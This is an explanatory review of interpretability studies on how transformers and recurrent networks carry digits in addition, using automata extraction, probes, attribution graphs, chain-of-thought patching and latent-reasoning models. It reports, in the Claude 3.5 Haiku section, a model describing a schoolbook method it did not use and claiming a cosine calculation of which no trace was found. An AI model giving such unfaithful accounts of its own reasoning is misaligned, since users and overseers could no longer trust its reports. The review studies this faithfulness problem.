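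The equivalence query is the difficult part, because querying the model gives answers to sums but can't confirm that a proposed state machine matches it. The imaginary model with a reach of six columns would give the same answers as a correct one in steps 1 to 4, but its true machine has seven states because it must also track how many 9s a carry has crossed. The shortest sums that reveal its error have eight columns, such as 09999995 + 00000005, where it would drop the leading 1 of 10,000,000.

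If the investigator knew the maximum number of states the model's machine could have, a finite test would be enough. Two machines of this kind with m and n states either always agree or differ on some input of at most m + n − 1 symbols. For the two-state and seven-state machines, that limit is eight columns. Nobody has a useful bound on the number of states for a trained transformer. With real systems, investigators replace the equivalence query with systematic testing, according to *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025). For addition, the tests should include carries across runs of 9s of every length.

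### L* on transformers

Two studies from 2024 applied L* to transformers by adapting a method that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had developed for recurrent neural networks (RNNs). Both studies used regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise.

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers to output the current state of a target machine after each symbol. The seven languages included strings of only ones, balanced brackets with limited nesting, and parity (strings with an odd number of ones). In place of the equivalence query, they compared the machine that L* proposed with a second machine built from the transformer's hidden states:

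1. Divide the space of hidden states just before the output layer into regions, and treat each region as a state. One example from each region determines where the next symbol leads.
2. Follow both machines in parallel, starting with the shortest strings.
3. If the proposed machine and the transformer label a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region corresponds to two states of the proposed machine, split the region and continue.
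5. If no conflict remains, accept the proposed machine.

They trained three transformers per language and recovered the target machine in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in under a second. But two of these successes were for parity, which the transformers had not learned properly. These models had trained on strings of 32 symbols. On strings of 100, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end they were right only 46 percent of the time. The extraction therefore returned the correct machine for models that did not follow it on long inputs. In the same way, an addition model that works only on short inputs could pass as a correct adder.

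The method did reveal mistakes that appeared on short strings. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings of ones, the models never learned to reject strings containing a zero. The extracted machines lacked the rejecting state and matched the models' predictions on every test.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used a less direct method. They trained BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string at once, to classify strings from 16 languages. They then trained an RNN to imitate both BERT's answers and its final hidden state. Finally, they ran L* on the RNN, using its hidden states in place of the missing equivalence query. The table gives the percentage of agreement for five of the languages. Half of the strings in each data set were valid, so chance agreement is 50 percent.

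| Language | BERT with correct answer | RNN with BERT | Extracted machine with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary numbers divisible by 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Parity | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 72.2 |

BERT learned 11 of the 16 languages, and for these the extracted machines agreed with it at least 95 percent of the time. Divisibility by 3 depends on every bit of a number, unlike divisibility by 4, which depends only on the last two. A machine needs only three states to decide divisibility by 3, one for each remainder, but the one Zhang and colleagues extracted had about 30. They take this as a sign that BERT had memorised particular sequences. This evidence is weak because the RNN agreed with BERT on only 65 percent of these strings, so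 many of the states may come from the RNN.

The parity result is stranger because the extracted machine matched BERT's answers almost perfectly, while the RNN it came from matched them only half the time. The machine therefore can't have described the RNN. If BERT gave almost every string the same answer, a machine that always gives that answer would also score close to 100 percent. Adriaensen and Maene object in general to extracting the machine through an RNN, because the extracted states correspond to the RNN's states and not to anything in the transformer.

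More recent work on transformers has moved away from queries. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of small transformers as programs in RASP, a language whose operations mirror attention and MLP blocks. They then removed every part that did not affect the models' answers. This reduced the program for finding the most frequent character in a string from 16,201,616 lines to three. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the models could handle inputs longer than those in training, and on none of the three where they could not.

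They accepted a program if it matched the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. That threshold would be too lenient for studying carries, since one-digit lookahead gets about 95 percent of leading digits right.

No published study appears to have used L* to extract a state machine from a transformer that adds. The closest results come from recurrent networks and rely on hidden states instead of queries.

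### Recurrent networks that add

An RNN is a more natural subject because earlier columns can affect later digits only through its single hidden state. If the RNN adds correctly from the right, that state must differ depending on whether there is a carry.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used this property in MIPS, a method that turns a trained RNN into a Python program. It has four steps:

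1. Search for the smallest RNN that performs the task perfectly in tests.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and record how each input moves the network from one cluster to another.
4. Label the clusters with bits or whole numbers and search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the transitions.

For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The two-state machine does not need to store the output bit, because it writes each digit during a transition. This RNN computes its output from the hidden state alone, so the state must contain both bits. A decimal version of the RNN would need 20 states. The number of states therefore depends on both the type of machine and the task.

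With a and b for the input bits and c for the carry, the resulting program computes

output = a XOR b XOR c, and next carry = 1 if a + b + c > 1, otherwise 0,

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Engineers know this as a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues proved with the verification tool Dafny that the program is correct for all pairs of 10-bit numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks but failed on addition in bases 3 through 7. The RNNs performed these tasks perfectly in tests, so the failures occurred in the extraction. Michaud and colleagues describe two general causes of failure: noise that puts a few wrong entries in the transition table, and networks that store continuous quantities instead of distinct states. They leave transformers to future work.

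Papazov and colleagues extracted a state machine for decimal addition from a recurrent network. The network controls a device that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learned from recordings of a schoolbook addition program, which showed every movement and written symbol but not the program's internal states. After training on 250 recordings with numbers of up to three digits, the best networks passed every test, with numbers of up to 5,000 digits. The researchers then grouped nearby hidden states and made the groups smaller until each symbol led from one group to exactly one other.

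Papazov and colleagues proved that the resulting machines add numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies to the network only if no further input would change the extracted machines. Their tests support this condition but do not prove it. Recovering the schoolbook method is less surprising than it would be for a network trained only on answers, because the recordings contained every schoolbook step.

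They also showed that an incorrect machine can pass every test on short examples. They built a 14-state machine for binary addition that matches the 11-state original at every step for all numbers within the training lengths, but stops too early on longer ones. They proved that for machines like these, which have unlimited memory, no general procedure can calculate a length beyond which further testing is unnecessary.

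### What the extracted states describe

L* is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarises. Under the theorem, two beginnings belong to the same state if every continuation gives them the same result. This definition depends only on a system's behaviour, not on how the system produces its answers. A machine extracted from queries therefore describes the function that a model computes, and its states need not exist inside the model.

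A transformer may well not maintain a carry from one column to the next, because attention can return to the digits of the question for every answer digit. For example, the five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped recalculated the tens carry when it reached the hundreds digit.

A transformer can be built to run a state machine step by step, but this takes many layers. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Its parity program passes the running result along one position per layer, so an input of N bits needs N − 1 layers. The paper also constructs a transformer that adds numbers of any length by repeating the same layer. This construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

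## Intermediate steps written in text and steps kept in hidden states

Language models can also describe their method in words or write out their steps before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a plot of hidden states or an extracted state machine. But models learn to write it largely from human examples, so the written steps may not be the ones that produce the answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

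In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared steps written in text with steps kept in hidden states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

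To find out what happened in the hidden states, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influence which others on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks with up to 30 million units, called features. Only a few hundred are active at each token, and many respond to something that people can name, such as a number ending in 6.
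2. Run the prompt and add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original, so that both give the same output on this prompt.
3. Keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the real run, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92, which gives the rough size of the answer. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for the pair 6 + 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer without a separate step that adds a carry to the tens.

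Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the pair 6 + 9 needs a feature of its own. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If f(a, b) is the amount by which the digits a and b exceed it, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. The model first needs features for particular pairs, much like entries in an addition table.

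The researchers tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Negating the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Negating the 6 + 9 features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. This second result is hard to explain with schoolbook addition, because without the units column, 3 + 5 in the tens column would leave every answer from 80 to 98 possible.

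### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows what information attention moves between tokens, but not why. The corrections in the second step have no interpretation. They are also substantial, since the largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7 percent. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. A carry could therefore exist in the model without appearing in the graph.

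The 6 + 9 feature also implies a carry, because 6 + 9 = 15. One experiment comes close to testing whether the model uses the feature to carry. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the year changed to 1998. This confirms that the feature sets the last digit, even in text that does not look like arithmetic. But 9 + 9 also produces a carry, so the tens digit would stay the same whether the model carried or took that digit from the size path. Replacing it with the feature for 1 + 2, which produces no carry, would distinguish the two methods. In 36 + 59, schoolbook addition would then give 83, while a size path estimate of about 92 would lead to 93.

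The model's explanation was partly right, since it did combine 6 and 9, but the graph does not support the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. Steps written before the answer can affect it, because later tokens can depend on them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives one example of written steps that appeared to match the model's internal computation and one of steps that did not. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model had active features for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found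 no trace of one.

### Steps written before the answer

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning steps. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. Three worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write out its steps, so here it writes steps including B = 5 and A = 1 + 5 before it answers 6. Every value is a single digit, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

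A linear probe was trained for each token position and layer to read the value of one variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. If the model had solved the problem before it wrote anything, a probe should have found the values in the hidden states for the question.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at that stage predicted B correctly 50.5 percent of the time and A 17.9 percent of the time. Accuracy rose above 90 percent only in the written equation that states each value, shortly before the value appears. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters gave similar results.

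An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It reported that models solve single-step parts such as B = 2 + 3 before they start writing. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B before the written steps. The last row comes from problems with an extra equation that the model does not need.

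| Value | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| B, one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, one step, not needed | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The likely reason is a change in how they tested the probes. In the published version, an expression such as 2 + 3 never appears in both the training and the test problems. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single-digit numbers have a single-digit result, so without this rule nearly every test expression would also have appeared in training. A probe could then learn that 2, 3 and a plus sign go with 5, even if the model had not yet added them. The interpretation of the unneeded value also changed. The earlier version concluded that models calculate everything and ignore what they don't need, while the published version suggests that they skip the unneeded calculations.

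Activation patching gives evidence that does not depend on this choice. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues replaced hidden states at the end of "B = 2 + 3" in the question with those from a problem with a different answer. The model always reached the other problem's answer when it wrote its own steps, but its answer never changed when they forced it to keep the original steps. The information from the question therefore reached the answer only through the written steps.

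The published version patched one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the question had little effect on the final answer, while patching the written steps often changed it. The value 5 in "B = 5" depended on the model's own copy of "B = 2 + 3" and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. In some other models, the question had a weak influence. Patching a written step also replaces the information about which token is at that position, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of anything else in the hidden state.

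Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation in these problems. The evidence supports this for the order of the steps, but it does not show how the model gets from 2 + 3 to 5 within a step. Claude's explanation was wrong on a question of this kind.

### Reading a hidden state as a token

What happens within a step takes place across the layers, before the next token appears. One way to follow it is the logit lens, which treats the hidden state after an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. If U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into logits, the lens calculates

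L(l) = U h(l)

for each layer l, usually after applying the model's final rescaling of the vector. The token with the highest score is the one the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing.

Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it cannot learn to do part of the arithmetic itself. But it detects only information that already favours particular output tokens. For example, it would miss a carry stored in a direction that does not affect the logits until a later layer uses it.

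In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) combined the lens with linear probes on the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 147 + 255 =". Their accuracy on the carries from the units, tens and hundreds columns began to rise around layer 14 and was nearly perfect by layer 19. The sum also became readable by layer 19, but the separate digits of the answer were reliably readable only after about layer 28. Under the lens, the correct token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

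Yan interprets this order as a calculation in stages that resembles the human method. Schoolbook addition would need the column sums before the carries, but Yan did not probe column sums. The late appearance of the digits is also puzzling, because Yan's probes for the sum chose between ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. If a probe can do that at layer 19, the units digit must be readable there, at least within that range. The digits may seem to appear later because of the probes' training data, which contained about 3,200 problems for each range of sums and 800 for the separate digits.

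In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a different order in Qwen-72B, a much larger model. They gave it long additions and read the running total from the hidden states at the plus signs. The units digit became readable in the earliest layers, followed by the tens and the hundreds, as in schoolbook addition. However, their main probes had a hidden layer, so they could have done some of the adding themselves. The units digit of a sum is also the easiest to calculate from the inputs, because it never needs a carry.

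Yan recommends patching and ablation as the next step, to test whether later layers use what the probes read.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some models take intermediate steps without writing them down. An ordinary model produces a token at each step, and that token becomes its next input. In Coconut and CODI, the model instead feeds its last hidden state, sometimes after a further transformation, back in as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times, often six, and then writes the answer. Researchers call the vectors that are fed back latent thoughts.

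Coconut and CODI differ mainly in training. Coconut starts with written steps and replaces them in stages with latent thoughts. CODI trains one network as both a teacher that writes the steps and a student that uses latent thoughts. The training pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer to match the teacher's.

When steps are kept in hidden states, there is no written explanation to compare with the computation, so researchers look for intermediate results in the vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, February 2026) studies small CODI models with three layers and six latent thoughts. Each problem starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 6 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 × 6 + 1 = 43, and the answer is 23, the remainder when 43 ×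 4 + 1 = 173 is divided by 50.

In these two-step problems, the logit lens detected the intermediate value at all six latent thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then tested at which positions this value affected the answer. They paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate values, and copied the hidden state at a single position from one problem into the other. In a separate test, they hid all but one position from the point where the model produces its answer.

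| Position | Swap gave the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position visible |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Marker after the thoughts | 0% | 4% |

The intermediate value was readable at thoughts 5 and 6, but swapping it there had almost no effect. The last column suggests that these thoughts contain usable copies of the value, but that the answer position can also read earlier copies, which the swap leaves unchanged. Swapping an early state has more effect because the model calculates the later thoughts from it.

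In problems with four or more steps, the lens and the probes reliably found only the last one or two intermediate values, even when there were 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts made little difference. When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and the lens and the probes no longer found even the last intermediate value.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information about earlier values each step erases. With a modulus of 50, multiplying either 43 or 38 by 10 leaves a remainder of 30, so the next value is the same in both cases. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge some values in this way. A model can therefore get many answers right by following only the last few steps. With a prime modulus, no input merges any values, so the answer depends on every step. They found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic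 with tables of random functions and directly controlled how many values each one merged.

### The same patterns without the mechanism

A readable intermediate value does not show that feeding hidden states back produced it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched controls, using versions of GPT-2-small trained on school arithmetic problems and on a task that requires following links through a graph. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut, but fixed, learned tokens replaced the fed-back vectors. Another used fed-back vectors with a mixed schedule that repeatedly returned to other stages of training.

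Researchers read the latent thoughts with the logit lens and counted how often the readings matched intermediate results in the written solutions. CODI's thoughts matched some of these results, and earlier work had taken such matches as a sign that the model uses its thoughts as a scratchpad. But the model with fixed tokens had a higher overall match rate. In every model, the agreement between a thought's position and that of the corresponding written step fell steeply after the first steps.

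The models differed much more when Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 41.9 | – | 79.0 | – |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |
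| Fixed tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

When the thoughts were removed, Coconut's arithmetic score fell by 28 percentage points and that of the model with fixed tokens fell by 5. The mixed-schedule model's score rose to 39.1 percent, close to that of the model trained on written steps. It had probably practised writing out steps in the earlier training stages and went back to doing so. On the graph task, most models did as well without their thoughts as with them.

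Ordinary PCA adds little to these findings. In a CODI model with about 1 billion parameters, the first principal component of the hidden states seems to point towards the marker that ends the reasoning, and the first two components together separate odd-numbered from even-numbered thoughts. Neither pattern identifies a number in the calculation. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation between steps in their logit-lens readings, including in the model that writes its steps.

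They used a related technique that selects directions by their effect on the training loss. For each problem, they calculated how small changes to a latent thought would affect the loss. They then kept enough of the leading directions of these gradients to account for 95 percent of their total strength. Removing these directions from the thoughts lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had little effect. The selected directions therefore influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show what they represent.

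### What a token keeps and what it loses

Writing a step as a token forces the model to choose one item from a fixed list. A single digit carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while a hidden state has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. This restriction can help with arithmetic because writing a running total restores an exact value for the next addition to start from. Without written steps, running totals become harder to read from the hidden states as a sum goes on. Chen and colleagues used probes to pick the running total from ten possibilities in Qwen-72B. The probes' best accuracy was 100 percent at the second plus sign, then 99, 74 and 62 percent at the next three, and 37 percent at the equals sign.

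When Llama-3.2-3B wrote an incorrect value for B, probes by Kudo and colleagues had often read the correct value from its hidden states a few tokens earlier. The following steps then took the incorrect value as input. A hidden state could also represent both 3 and 4 as possible first digits of the answer to 147 + 255 until the model has added the units, but the model can write only one of them.

Latent thoughts could in principle hold several candidates at once, but when Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to arithmetic, they rarely found two or more intermediate results in the same thought. The clearer advantage of latent thoughts is that they shorten the output. CODI reached 41.8 percent accuracy without writing any steps, against 41.9 percent for the model that writes them.

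Nobody can check or correct a latent thought by reading it. If a model writes "B = 5", a person can change the 5 to a 6 and see whether the answer changes. To run the same test on a latent vector, they must first find where the value is stored and how the model encodes it.

Written steps show results only at the points where the model produces a token. Prompting for smaller steps, such as every column sum and carry, can bring more of the calculation into the text, but the model may then use a different method. Raju and Netrapalli suspected this when Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy became more regular under a prescribed digit-by-digit procedure. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out carries under such instructions, they would be poor evidence of how it produces 95 in a single word.

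## Hidden states and errors compared in the same model

Evidence from hidden states is easiest to compare with evidence from mistakes when both come from the same model and sums. *The Shape of Addition*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides both for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers that writes one digit per token. The researchers gave it 10,000 additions of three 10-digit numbers. The model got only 28 percent of the answers in the test set completely right.

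When three numbers are added, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. The researchers stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so every hidden state they studied came after only correct digits, and no mistake could result from an earlier one. They mostly analyzed the hidden state after the last layer, just before the model writes the fifth digit, and they selected problems so that the three carries were equally common at that digit.

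### What two principal components hid

The first two principal components of these hidden states account for 9.8 and 8.2 percent of the variance. A plot of the two shows rough clusters for the digit the model is about to write, but no sign of the carry.

The researchers then used UMAP and t-SNE, two nonlinear methods that arrange points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Both gave ten clear clusters, one for each digit, with separate strands in each cluster for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Problems with the same column sum formed a chain through neighbouring clusters. If the column sum ends in 1, for example, carries of 0, 1 and 2 give the digits 1, 2 and 3, and the chain runs through those three clusters in order. Most mistakes lay in the gaps between clusters.

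PCA may have failed because the carry has too little variance to appear in the first two components, as in the worked example, where it accounted for 1.5 percent of the variance. The researchers attribute the failure to a nonlinear arrangement, but their logistic regression probe, which is linear, read the carry from the same layer and position with 96.8 percent accuracy.

UMAP and t-SNE can distort distances, so the researchers repeated the analysis in the original 2,560-dimensional space. For column sums ending in 3, they measured how far each hidden state was from the average state for digit 4 with a carry of 1. They ordered the problems by how close the lower columns came to producing a larger carry. Along this order, the distance fell and then rose in a V shape, with the mistakes between the groups of correct answers. Most other column sums showed the same pattern. The exceptions were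 sums ending in 8 or 9, where the chain would have to pass from digit 9 to digit 0.

The chains are therefore not an artefact of the projection, but they don't show how the model computes the carry. After the last layer, the model only converts the hidden state into logits, so a state between the clusters for 4 and 5 gives those two digits similar logits. Any method that makes the two digits about equally likely could produce such a state.

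### A carry estimate that the model rounds down

*The Shape of Addition* explains the mistakes with a continuous estimate of the carry. With tᵢ for the column sums as before, define

Φᵢ = tᵢ₋₁/10 + tᵢ₋₂/100 + … + t₀/10ⁱ.

The researchers call this the carry potential. Rounding it down gives the exact carry into column i. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

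The model supposedly estimates this number with some noise and then rounds down. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let δ be the part of Φ after the decimal point. The probability that the carry is wrong is then

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are too low and the second covers carries that are too high. With σ = 0.05, the error rate is 50 percent at a whole number, 16 percent at a distance of 0.05, 2.3 percent at 0.1 and almost zero halfway between two whole numbers.

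The researchers fitted this curve to the rate of off-by-one digit errors, which made up 93 percent of errors at the fifth digit. The best fit had a noise level of σ ≈ 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. The noise was about the same for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and about 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers. For Qwen3-4B, it rose to about 0.12 when the model added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the usual pattern.

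The curve describes where mistakes occur better than how many there are. In long random sums, all values of δ are equally likely, so the average error rate is 2σ/√(2π), or about 0.8σ. For σ = 0.05, that is 4 percent per digit, so roughly two thirds of the answers would be completely right. The model got only 28 percent right, so it must also make many mistakes that the fitted noise doesn't explain.

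The researchers always took the model's most likely token, so the same sum gets the same answer every time. "Noise" here therefore stands for whatever else in the input affects the answer. The formula predicts how often the model gets a kind of sum wrong, but not which individual sums it gets wrong.

Drawing this curve doesn't require access to the model's hidden states, because Φ depends only on the digits in the question and the error rate only on the digits in the answer. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, applied it to multiplication in this way. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best fit had an R² of −1.74, which is worse than a flat line. Across all their problems, 92.7 percent of the model's wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. A carry that is one too high or too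 low always changes the digit's parity, so it can't explain most of these mistakes. A representation that only distinguishes odd from even could explain them, although two models from other families showed no such pattern.

### Sums that separate the noise model from one-digit lookahead

One-digit lookahead, the rule that Baeumel and colleagues derived from a probe, guesses the carry whenever the digits in the next column sum to 9. The noise model also uses the columns further right. The table shows how often each would get the hundreds digit wrong when adding two numbers, if σ is still 0.05.

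| Sum | Tens digits sum to | Units digits sum to | Φ | Lookahead errors | Noise model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 142 + 253 = 395 | 9 | 5 | 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 144 + 255 = 399 | 9 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 12 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 = 408 | 9 | 18 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 18 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
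| 150 + 250 = 400 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

The clearest case is 140 + 250. Under lookahead, it is indistinguishable from 147 + 255, so the answer is a guess, while the noise model is nearly always right. σ comes from sums of three numbers, and the noise grew as the researchers added more numbers, so σ is probably smaller for two. That would make the contrast in this row greater.

The last row shows a weakness of the noise model. When Φ is exactly a whole number, the noise model predicts a 50 percent error rate however small the noise is, but a language model seems unlikely to get 150 + 250 wrong half the time. Φ is almost never exactly whole in the middle columns of long random sums, where the curve fits best.

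The noise model may nevertheless explain why Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did better than lookahead allows on Baeumel and colleagues' two test sets where the tens digits sum to 9. Mistral scored 77 percent when the units digits produced a carry and 71 percent when they did not, while Gemma scored 81 and 86 percent, respectively. For random units digits, the noise model predicts 68 and 76 percent with σ = 0.05, and 76 and 85 percent with σ = 0.03. It also predicts the nearly perfect scores that both models achieved on the other three sets.

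A model that reads the units column correctly about half the time and otherwise guesses could produce similar scores. Sorting the mistakes by the sum of the units digits would distinguish the two explanations. If noise explains the scores, mistakes should be concentrated where that sum is close to 10, whereas they should occur equally often for every sum if the model reads the column only some of the time.

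The errors of larger models also fit the noise model, though less specifically. Bie and colleagues found close carry errors, in which the next column's total is 9 or 10. These correspond to values of Φ from 0.9 up to 1.1. With σ = 0.05, about 98 percent of the noise model's errors in two-number sums would fall in this range.

### What the hidden states add

A digit that is one too low could come from a carry that is one too low or from a mistake in adding the column. The output is the same in both cases, but the hidden states can help tell the two causes apart. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the fifth digit.

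| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Carry-in | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Φ, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.4% |

The researchers trained another probe to read the whole column sum, from 0 to 27, and tested it on equal numbers of the model's right and wrong answers. It was correct 89 percent of the time. Even if all its misreadings were on wrong answers, the probe still read the column sum correctly for almost four fifths of them. This supports the view that most of the mistakes come from the carry.

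In probes on the other layers, the column sum and the correct digit were almost unreadable up to layer 23, and both became readable abruptly at layer 24. The error in reading Φ dropped at the same layer. The logit lens could not find the digit until about layer 30. The probes give no sign of the schoolbook order, in which column sums come before carries.

To test the chains by intervention, the researchers chose problems whose column sum ends in 3. They calculated the direction from the average hidden state for digit 4 with a carry of 1 to the average for digit 5 with a carry of 2, and moved individual hidden states along it. They report four examples:

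- A correct 5, with Φ = 2.36, became a 4 after a push of about −0.5.
- A wrong 5, with Φ = 1.96, became a 4 after a push of only about −0.1.
- A wrong 4, with Φ = 2.00, became a 5 after a push of about 0.3.
- A correct 4, with Φ = 1.62, became a 5 after a push of about 0.5.

The mistakes were thus closer to the border than the correct answers were. However, the researchers made these changes after the last layer, where only a rescaling and the conversion to logits remain. Pushing a state from the average for 4 towards the average for 5 should make 5 more likely whether the model used a carry or not. Changing the carry at an earlier layer, as the study of multiplication with spaces between digits did, would be a stronger test.

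### Correcting the digit from its parts

The researchers also used what the probes read to correct the model's answers:

1. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another estimates Φ.
2. Every carry that results from rounding down a number within 0.1 of the estimate counts as plausible.
3. If the column sum plus a plausible carry gives the model's digit, the digit stays.
4. Otherwise, the method replaces it with the digit obtained from the column sum and the estimate of Φ, rounded down.

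This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 percent. It corrected 30 percent of the wrong digits and left 98 percent of the right ones unchanged. Without the tolerance of 0.1, it corrected 44 percent of the wrong digits but changed more of the right ones, and the share of completely correct answers fell to 23.2 percent.

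The method calculates the new digit outside the model and doesn't change the model's own computation, although the researchers regard the result as causal evidence for their account. The result shows that the hidden state contains useful information about the column sum and the carry. A simpler method that replaces the model's digit with one read directly by a probe did almost as well, at 89.1 percent, and did better on Qwen3-8B.

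When the researchers replaced the probe's estimate of the carry with the true carry, still without any tolerance, accuracy rose from 86.7 to 96.0 percent. Supplying the true column sum instead raised it only to 90.5 percent. The carry estimate is therefore the weaker of the two, although the probe may be responsible for some of that weakness.

Even if the noise formula fitted perfectly, it could not determine how the model uses these parts. Suppose that one model adds up the column exactly, estimates the carry with noise ε and rounds it down. Another never computes a carry. It estimates the size of the sum from this column down, with the same noise, and rounds that. Because the column sum t is a whole number,

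t + ⌊Φ + ε⌋ = ⌊t + Φ + ε⌋.

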